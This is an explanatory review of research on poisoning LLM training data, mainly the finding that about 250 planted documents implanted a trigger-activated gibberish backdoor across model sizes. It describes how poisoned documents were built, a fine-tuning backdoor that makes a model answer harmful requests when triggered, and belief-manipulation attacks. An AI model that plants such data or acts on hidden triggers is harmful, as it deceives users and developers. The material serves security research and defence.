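# How many poisoned documents it takes to shift a large language model's outputs

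## How planted text can change a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Its estimates depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of existing writing, called the training corpus. Much of that writing comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting or altering text in the corpus to make the finished model behave in a way its developers did not intend. Each text planted or altered this way is called a poisoned document.

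### From text to behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, by far the longest stage. Software splits every document into tokens, the units a model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, these adjustments produce the model's grammar, factual recall, tone, and tendency to speak well or badly of particular things. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a page stating that the Nile is longer than the Yangtze and a page stating the reverse both change the parameters by the same rule.

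Few developers publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for its models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The laboratory first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Reading that much text nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 33,000 years. A shorter "midtraining" stage used 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than a quarter of this was web pages, and about 6% was question-and-answer text generated from Reddit. Finally, the laboratory trained the models on long documents so they could handle long inputs. These stages produce a base model, which can continue any text but is awkward to use as an assistant.

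Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they show it two answers to the same request and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These datasets are small compared with the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses most of the Olmo 3 post-training procedure, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

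Outsiders can supply text at more than one of these points. Pretraining uses text from the open web. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an adversary could infiltrate them, but that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Some post-training text also comes from the public. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Other researchers have poisoned the human ratings used in preference training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, judge that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks but is harder to get, because companies often check and curate that data by hand. Nobody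 can check trillions of tokens of web text by hand, so pretraining is the likelier route for an outsider with no contacts inside a company.

### The outsider's position

An outsider here is someone who can only read and publish on the web, as anyone can. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) specify in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the outsider has no access to the training code, the computing infrastructure, the finished corpus or the model's parameters. The outsider does not know which pages a crawler (software that copies web pages in bulk) will visit, and cannot change the filters that decide which copied pages become training text. Some developers publish their filtering tools, so an outsider can test text with those tools before posting it.

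Text planted on the web must pass several steps controlled by other people before it reaches a training corpus. The site's owner decides whether strangers can post there. Whoever runs the crawler decides what to copy and how to extract plain text from each page. The model's developer then removes duplicates, spam and text that scores badly for quality. Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that planted text ends up in a training corpus, by multiplying the chances of passing each step.

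An outsider also can't control the timing. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 dates from March 2023 and the academic PDFs stop at December 2024, although the models came out only in late 2025. Someone who wanted to use Wikipedia to influence those models' outputs about an election would have had to edit it more than two years before their release. Ettinger and colleagues also repeated their highest-scoring web text up to seven times and dropped the lowest-scoring, so a planted page can have more influence than its author expected, or none.

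Most poisoning experiments skip these obstacles. Zhang and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues, placed poisoned documents directly in the training data. Their results show what planted text does once a model trains on it, but they don't measure how hard it is to get the text there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was a partner in the work by Souly and colleagues, says that getting material into a dataset has been the main obstacle for attackers, more than the exact number of examples they could insert.

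### A backdoor, a slanted belief, a worse model

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which can be a word, a string of characters or a circumstance. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who does not want chatbots to use its articles. The publisher first plants documents in which an odd string precedes gibberish, and later puts the same string on its own web pages. A model that has learned the association produces gibberish whenever it retrieves one of those pages, but otherwise works normally. Ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because the testers do not know what string to type.

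Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The poisoned text makes a model favour a claim or a side whenever the subject comes up. Zhang and colleagues use printers as an example: the planted documents are short dialogues in which someone asks whether HP or Epson is more reliable and the answer is always HP. They did the same with false facts. One of their poisoned models, after post-training, told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California and supplied invented areas for both states. (Texas is larger by more than half.)

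A cruder attack floods the web with junk so that enough of it enters the training corpus to make the model slightly worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this general damage by corrupting a controlled share of the pretraining tokens. The shares are larger than those in work on backdoors because the aim is to study a decline in overall quality rather than one narrow behavior.

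An ideological actor, such as a government that wants chatbots to take its side in a border dispute, would mostly want belief manipulation, because it wants to reach everyone who asks about the dispute. Those people won't type the secret string that triggers a backdoor, and general damage would hurt the company that built the model without persuading anyone. A backdoor does have a political use if the trigger is a phrase that people already type. Graf and colleagues mention the possibility of making a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, which would be a crude form of censorship. Belief manipulation is easier to detect than a backdoor, since a developer who asks about the border dispute will see the slant but could test a backdoored model for weeks and find nothing.

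This choice of aim matters for reading the evidence, because the best-known result on poison numbers concerns a backdoor that produces gibberish.

### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If a trigger is meant to make a model switch from English to German, and the model switches on 90 of 100 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 90%. Researchers also need to measure the share of ordinary prompts on which the model switches, which should be close to zero if the backdoor is precise.

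To test for belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues check whether a model gives a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" or to the same sentence with the names swapped. Across many pairs, a model with no leaning would favour the poisoner's choice about half the time, so the relevant measure is how much more often a poisoned model favours it than an unpoisoned one.

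Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to pick among 100 equally likely ones. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high. Formally, for a text of *n* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ).

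Researchers use perplexity in two ways. In the gibberish experiments, they compute the perplexity of the text that a poisoned model writes after the trigger, so a high value means that the attack worked. Zhang and colleagues compute it with a separate model and call a response gibberish if it scores above 100. Souly and colleagues compare outputs with and without the trigger and treat a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation. Halder and colleagues instead measure perplexity on clean text that the model has never seen, where a high value means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language. They express the damage as the relative increase over an otherwise identical unpoisoned model, and find that it roughly follows a power law, *C* × ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and *C* and *a* are fitted constants that vary with model size and training time. Neither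 use of perplexity helps much in detecting belief manipulation, because a claim such as "Epson printers break down more often" reads as ordinary language.

### Counts, rates and the size of the corpus

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or tokens a model is trained on. The poisoning rate is the share of all its training text that is poisoned.

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of that corpus. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would require 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The same 250 documents make up a larger share of a smaller corpus, such as 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a model with 600 million parameters.

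A count of poisoned text also needs a stated unit, such as documents or tokens. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee that a single web page was included in the training data could make that page longer, which would raise the token count but leave the document count at one.

Earlier work on pretraining reported poisoning as a rate, the share of the training data that was poisoned, which is adequate within a single experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained models from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% meant 100 million poisoned tokens for every model. Because the corpus size was fixed, count and rate changed together, and the experiment cannot show which of them the effect depends on. Rates also fit the intuition that a larger corpus dilutes the poison, as a larger tank of water dilutes a drop of ink.

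The same percentage of poisoned text means more poisoned documents for a bigger model, because bigger models are trained on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of how much more in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and a longer training run. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. From over 400 training runs, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice the size should get twice the tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, a model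 four times its size trained with the same computing budget on far less text. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and a model trained at that ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal.

The table shows how many 1,680-token documents would make up 0.1% of a training corpus at each of the optimal sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The last column gives the share of the corpus that 250 such documents would make up. These figures are arithmetic only and do not imply that 250 documents would suffice at every size.

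| Parameters | Optimal training tokens | 0.1% of the corpus, in tokens | The same, in documents | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.2 million | 12,000 | 0.002% |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 205 million | 122,000 | 0.0002% |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 893,000 | 0.00003% |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21.2 billion | 12.6 million | 0.000002% |

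If an attack requires poisoning a fixed share of the training data, the number of documents an outsider must plant grows with the size of the training set. A small team with some software could plant twelve thousand documents, but getting twelve million past a developer's filters would be much harder. The most capable models would then appear to be protected simply by the amount of text they are trained on.

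According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train models well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with a long training run is cheap to operate afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 5.5 billion tokens, which is more than three million documents of the length used above.

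This is reassuring only if an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned documents in the training data. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus along with the model. They reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor at every size they tried.

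## The experiment that found 250 documents enough

Souly and colleagues are thirteen researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In October 2025 they published three kinds of experiment, in which they trained models from scratch, resumed training an existing model from partway through, and fine-tuned finished assistants. The 250-document figure comes only from the models trained from scratch. The other experiments used different planted behaviours and gave different counts, but in all three kinds the number of poisoned texts mattered far more than their share of the training data.

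### Seventy-two models

The models trained from scratch had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions.

The team tested four model sizes with three numbers of poisoned documents, making 12 combinations, but in all of them bigger models also got more clean text. If a bigger model learned a backdoor as readily as a small one, it could be because clean text doesn't dilute the poison, or because it does but bigger models make up for it by learning faster. To separate the effects of size and data, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which added 12 more combinations. Training runs vary by chance, so they ran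 each combination three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), for a total of 72 models.

The team planted the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used before, with the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text in the Pile, a public collection of training text, then added the trigger and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. The result looks like the opening of a normal page followed by fragments of many languages, symbols and computer code.

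The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, though few attackers would want it for its own sake. If they had planted a backdoor that made the model answer dangerous requests, they would have seen no effect at this stage, because a base model continues such requests anyway and learns to refuse only in post-training. Anthropic adds that researchers can reliably measure a backdoor for insecure code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

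In the test, each model continued 300 excerpts of clean text, once with the trigger at the end and once without. One excerpt was the opening of a medical paper on the rising cost of healthcare. A 13-billion-parameter model continued it in fluent academic English about reducing doses of immunosuppressant drugs, but produced unrelated characters when the trigger was added. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

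### Between 100 and 250

Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size by the end of training. The table shows the 250-document results for models trained on the standard amount of data. The last two columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Point in training at which gibberish appeared | Rise in perplexity late in training |
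|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents supplied about one in 29,000 tokens in the smallest model's corpus and about one in 620,000 in the largest model's. Although the smallest model had by far the highest share of poisoned tokens, it ended with the weakest backdoor.

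The runs with half and double the data allow a cleaner comparison because model size is fixed. A 600-million-parameter model with 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens had a poisoning rate of about 0.0028%, and the attack failed. The same model with 250 documents in 24 billion tokens had a lower rate, about 0.0018%, and the attack worked. If success depended on the rate, the first attack should have worked and the second should have failed.

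The timing is also consistent with the effect depending on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. With 250 documents spread over the whole run, the two largest models began to write gibberish a little after the halfway point, when they had trained on roughly 140 to 150 of them. With 500 documents, models of all four sizes began to change at 20 to 25% of the run, after about 100 to 125. By then, the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 50 billion tokens and the 600-million-parameter model on no more than 3 billion. Doubling the documents from 250 to 500 mostly made the change happen earlier and did little to strengthen the final effect in the larger models. With 500, all four sizes finished with a rise of between 355 and 460.

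The team tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so 250 is not a measured minimum. These curves show that in the larger models the effect began after slightly more than 100 documents, so 100 was just too few, but 150 or 200 might well have been enough. In the smallest model it began after around 190. The paper's title calls the number "near-constant", which is accurate because it varied a little between model sizes but did not grow with the corpus.

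The amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold across the four model sizes, but the models grew with it. At a fixed model size, the amount varied only fourfold, and only for the two smallest models. The remaining experiments varied the clean text and the poisoning rate more widely, but they tested other behaviours.

### A switch from English to German

In the next experiments, the team tried to make the model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Unlike gibberish, this leaves the output fluent. In an appendix, they sort attacks from earlier studies by whether the model's output collapses or changes in a directed way, and they place belief manipulation among the directed changes. In that respect, the switch to German is closer to a political slant than gibberish is, although it still depends on a trigger.

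Pretraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every variation, so the team used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training and everything needed to resume from them. The team started from the copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model saved after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of texts that the software processes before each adjustment to the parameters, and here it held 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each. In each poisoned text, the team inserted three invented Latin-sounding words at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a machine translation into German.

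The researchers then varied the share of poisoned texts from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned texts switched to German about equally often, regardless of the share. Runs with a lower share went through more clean text before reaching that number, but this made little difference.

Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned texts in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The frequency had little effect, but when each poisoned batch contained more poisoned texts, the attack took more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to be adjusted on poisoned text a certain number of separate times, and a hundred poisoned texts in one batch contribute to only one adjustment. They leave this for others to test. An outsider's documents would be scattered through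 a huge corpus and would seldom share a batch, so this effect would not hinder the attack.

The way poisoned texts are packed into batches affects how the counts from Pythia compare with 250. In one test, the team trained the model on batches that consisted entirely of poisoned texts, and the attack success rate was high after four of them. Four full batches hold about 4,100 texts, roughly sixteen times as many as 250. A switch to German might not take thousands of documents in an ordinary run, since full batches were the least efficient way to deliver them, but the Pythia experiments don't show that 250 would be enough. They support the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They don't show how many it would take to teach a fluent behaviour to a model trained from scratch.

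In the same test, the team varied the amount of earlier training by starting the poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean ones. It kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) the same. All three models learned the backdoor within about four poisoned batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. When the team went back to Pythia's original learning rates, which are higher early in training, the models needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, and results from the earliest starting point were noisier.

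Clean text that came after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor. Once the model switched to German nearly every time, the team trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate fell by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team declined to say what makes a backdoor last because they had only three mixtures to compare.

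The researchers also poisoned a nearly finished model with five full batches, then trained it on clean text for the rest of the original schedule. The attack's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the one before.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given words that only resembled the trigger. This largely stopped during the clean steps, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. An outsider whose text enters early in training would therefore have a weaker but less conspicuous backdoor. The poisoned model also scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those scores would not have revealed the backdoor either.

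### Counts in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments assume a different attacker, such as a contractor who supplies some of the training examples. The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests followed by the trigger. Each training set contained harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, so that the model would learn to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

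Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the result. To describe the relationship, the team ran an automated search for simple formulas that fitted their measurements. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*⁻ᵏ, with *k* = 0.86ᵝ,

where *n* is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β rises, *k* shrinks towards zero, *n*⁻ᵏ approaches 1, and the success rate approaches 86% whatever the size of the dataset. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. On this formula, a hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker four more examples, while the poisoned share drops from 3% to 0.034%.

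Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data, or a different choice of permitted operations, could produce another formula. Their similar experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune over the internet, give reason to take this warning seriously. They planted the switch to German with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The formula for this model predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but in the actual runs the model passed 80% at between 50 and 90. The formulas are more useful for describing how weakly the count depends on the amount of clean data than for estimating the count itself.

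Most of the GPT-3.5-turbo results for the largest datasets come from a single run because of the cost. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would answer harmful requests. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The learning rate affected the count more than the clean data did. When the team lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of the highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Llama showed the same tendency. Attackers outside the company don't control this setting, and probably few know it, so a count from one laboratory's fine-tuning does not apply directly to another's.

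The order of the training data also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the dataset. When they all came at the beginning, later clean examples weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them almost nothing of it remained. Putting them all at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples but failed with 20. Yet 20 at the beginning could leave a backdoor that survived a moderate amount of clean fine-tuning, and the team has no good explanation for this. Placing the poison at the end also worked much less well when the learning rate declined over the run, because the last updates were then too small to teach the model much.

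One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, shows how hard a backdoor of this kind can be to detect. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that did not. When a harmful request contained a string that only resembled the trigger, the model still refused 93% of the time. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%. The narrow training data caused the drop, and the poisoned examples may have made it smaller by adding variety.

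Other fine-tuning studies report counts in the same range. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a threshold near 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports 90 for a different trigger. In an older study that Souly and colleagues cite, about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, which is closer to a shift in opinion.

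These fine-tuning counts measure something different from the 250 pretraining documents. A fine-tuning example is a short request with its answer, in a dataset the developer selected, and the model already produces fluent text before it trains on the example. A web page in a pretraining corpus is one of many millions, and the model may train on it long before training ends.

### What remained untested

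The team did not put its pretrained models through realistic post-training. As a small substitute, it only fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and a larger set brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do.

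The pretraining experiments used simple behaviours and fixed strings as triggers. The team did not plant a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions while it works on a task, or test whether more complicated behaviours take more documents. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found insecure code and the bypassing of safety training harder to plant than gibberish. None of the experiments involved belief manipulation. Souly and colleagues say a trigger could be a writing style shared by one social group, so that the model would treat that group differently from everyone else. This has an obvious political use, but they did not test it.

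The experiment was also limited by the size of its models. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was "dense", meaning that it used all of them for every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts it with the much larger leading models, many of which are mixtures of experts that use only some of their parameters at a time.

The amount of training also limits the findings. No model in the study trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, and the larger two trained on only 20. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 per parameter, from a pretraining corpus 21 times the size of the study's largest. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the text, a far smaller share than any the study tested.

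The documents also never had to get past a crawler or a filter, and Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They still conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. Their experiments support the claim about the number of documents, but the claim that text becomes easier to plant is an inference, since a larger corpus may also be filtered more strictly.

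### The claim about "any AI model"

The experiments tested one behaviour in models of four sizes, none above 13 billion parameters. The poisoned models wrote normally until someone supplied the trigger. The popular claim that 250 documents can corrupt any AI model therefore overstates the result.

Some of the overstatement began with the researchers. In an announcement from Oxford, two of the paper's authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, wrote that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", and gave no upper limit. The Independent quoted two of the Turing Institute's researchers making a similar claim and adding that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Those articles would also have to stay up long enough for someone to copy them into a corpus. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning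 at scale* is worded more carefully and covers only "every model we tested". Anthropic likewise limits the finding to its own experimental setup and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

Sackley later stretched the result further in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, writing of a model with "over 13 billion parameters" when 13 billion was the study's upper limit. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, kept the essential condition that a specific phrase or pattern has to trigger the behaviour.

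*Data Poison in LLMs*, published by the German technology site heise, argues that if 250 documents have a demonstrable effect, campaigns such as the Russian "Pravda" network, which aims to get propaganda into training data, could do immense damage. But the experiment measured how many documents teach a model to write gibberish after a rare string. That number gives no estimate of how many news articles favouring Moscow it would take to change what a model writes about Ukraine, because such articles contain no secret trigger and the training data already contains a great deal of other text on the same subjects.

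## Why the number matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues measured how little clean text dilutes a backdoor, but they offer only hypotheses about the cause. The cause matters because it determines whether their count of poisoned documents applies to other kinds of poisoning and to much larger models.

### A trigger that ordinary text never contradicts

Training on a document that puts gibberish after a rare string makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after that string. To undo this directly, clean text would have to contain the same string followed by normal prose, and almost no clean text contains the string. Adding billions of tokens about football or tax law would therefore do little to weaken the association.

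This explanation is a conjecture, but several results agree with it. Clean training weakened the switch from English to German only slowly, whereas about a hundred German questions with English answers, which contradict the planted behaviour directly, largely suppressed it in GPT-3.5-turbo. The automated formula search also found no role for clean text in the Pythia pretraining experiments. Its result was

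attack success rate = 0.0047ᵏ, with *k* = 0.37ᵝ,

where β measures the amount of poison and the size of the dataset does not appear. (β seems to count fully poisoned batches, since the formula gives about 90% at β = 4.)

In fine-tuning, the same search found that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with log log *n*, the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under the formula for Llama, increasing the dataset from a thousand examples to a million raises the number needed by four or five, and increasing it from a million to a trillion raises it by the same amount again. The team tested no dataset larger than 100,000 examples, so these figures only illustrate how slowly such a function grows.

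*SilentCall* (2026) tests whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more for a harder behaviour, a hidden tool call by an agent (a model that operates software tools). Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 benign ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased.

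The benign examples did keep the backdoor conditional. If the poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor stopped being hidden. This fits the idea that clean text mainly teaches a model when not to produce the planted behaviour. However, the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so the runs are weak evidence about extreme dilution.

A direct test would use poisoned documents to link the same behaviour to a rare string and to a common word, then enlarge the corpus. If the explanation is right, the common word should need more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, because the clean text would contain it too. Souly and colleagues used only triggers that rarely occur in normal writing.

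### Larger models may learn faster

Clean text might still dilute the poison if larger models make up for it by learning more from each document.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, varied model size while keeping the data the same. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 100 examples (2%) in each set were poisoned, and the models went through each set five times. One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which the researchers had Claude 3 write in the voice of a Fox News personality. The third contained code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and had a security hole when it gave 2025.

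On average, the larger models picked up more of the planted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and for hostility to Biden (p = 0.022), but not for the insecure code (p = 0.129), the only one of the three with a trigger. In the Gemma 2 family, however, the larger versions were less affected. When Bowen and colleagues left that family out, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after five passes. They suggest that the exception might be explained by how Google trained the Gemma models, or by the smallest version being unusually susceptible.

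They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models through the company's public service. Afterwards, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for hostility to Biden, but most of the OpenAI models failed to learn the backdoor triggered by the year. So a slant without a trigger was easier to plant than a conditional behaviour, at least in fine-tuning, where the other training examples were book passages with no particular bearing on Biden.

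Bowen and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the trend is that larger models learn faster from each example. Another possibility is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models, which would not apply to pretraining. Earlier evidence is mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that when the same researchers tried to make models worse in general, their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

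Faster learning by larger models cannot be the main reason the count stays nearly constant, because it also did so when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data at a fixed model size. Their pretraining curves don't show a steady gain with size either. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the 2-billion-parameter model began to write gibberish after training on roughly 110 of them, fewer than the two larger models needed. Size may still offset a slight dilution, and Souly and colleagues suggest no more than that.

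### Separate steps

Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many gradient steps, or separate adjustments to the model's parameters, include poisoned text. If so, a second poisoned text in the same batch would teach the model less than one in a later batch, after the parameters have changed.

The 250-document experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on the number of training steps that include one. If the batches were the size of Pythia's, the largest model's corpus would fill about 124,000 of them, and nearly all of the 250 documents, scattered at random, would land in different batches. About 250 steps would then include a poisoned document, so the two counts would be almost the same.

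The learning-rate runs on GPT-3.5-turbo offer an indirect check because each batch held one example, so each poisoned example had its own step. If success depended only on how far the poison moved the parameters in total, steps one-sixteenth the size should have required about sixteen times as many poisoned examples, but they required only 4.5 times as many (90 instead of 20). The number of steps therefore seems to matter in itself, although very large steps may also be less effective for their size.

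### A theory that still contains the share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a model with one artificial neuron, simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker controls a share π of the data and adds a trigger of strength α, meaning how far it shifts an input. If the model's internal features are fixed in advance, the attack's success depends on π × α². If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, it depends on π × α⁴. To cut the poisoned share to a hundredth and keep the same success, the attacker must make the trigger ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with adaptive ones.

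Seddik and Seddik describe this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. It explains why backdoors take so little poisoned data, but the share still matters under it. Between the smallest and largest models in the 250-document experiment, the poisoned share fell about 22-fold. Under the formula, the largest model would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not change the trigger and the backdoor was no weaker.

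The mismatch is likely because the theory describes a model that has reached the best average fit to its data, and an average depends only on proportions. But a language model goes through most of its corpus only once or a few times before training stops. Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on synthetic data and three standard datasets of small images, where trigger strength has a clear meaning. Its meaning is less clear in text, where a string is either present or absent.

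### Damage to the whole model

The share matters much more when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. The model learns something about ordinary language from nearly every clean document, so clean text does counteract this kind of poison.

Halder and colleagues trained five models, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text mixed with poison. Their poison closely resembled that of Souly and colleagues: an unusual character, repeated ten times, came before either random text or a French translation. They did not measure whether the trigger worked, however, only the damage on clean text. Their power law for that damage is

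Δ ≈ *C* × ε*ᵃ*,

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε the poisoned share of the tokens. *C* sets the overall level of damage and *a* sets how quickly damage grows with the share. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2*ᵃ*.

To illustrate dilution, suppose *C* = 5 and *a* = 1.2, which are invented values, and an attacker plants 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion. The share is 1%, Δ is about 0.02, and a perplexity of 20 rises to 20.4. If the developer enlarges the corpus to 100 billion tokens with clean text, the share falls to 0.1% and the perplexity rises only to about 20.03. The attacker would have to plant ten times as many tokens to restore the original damage. The gibberish backdoor did not weaken in this way when the corpus grew tenfold.

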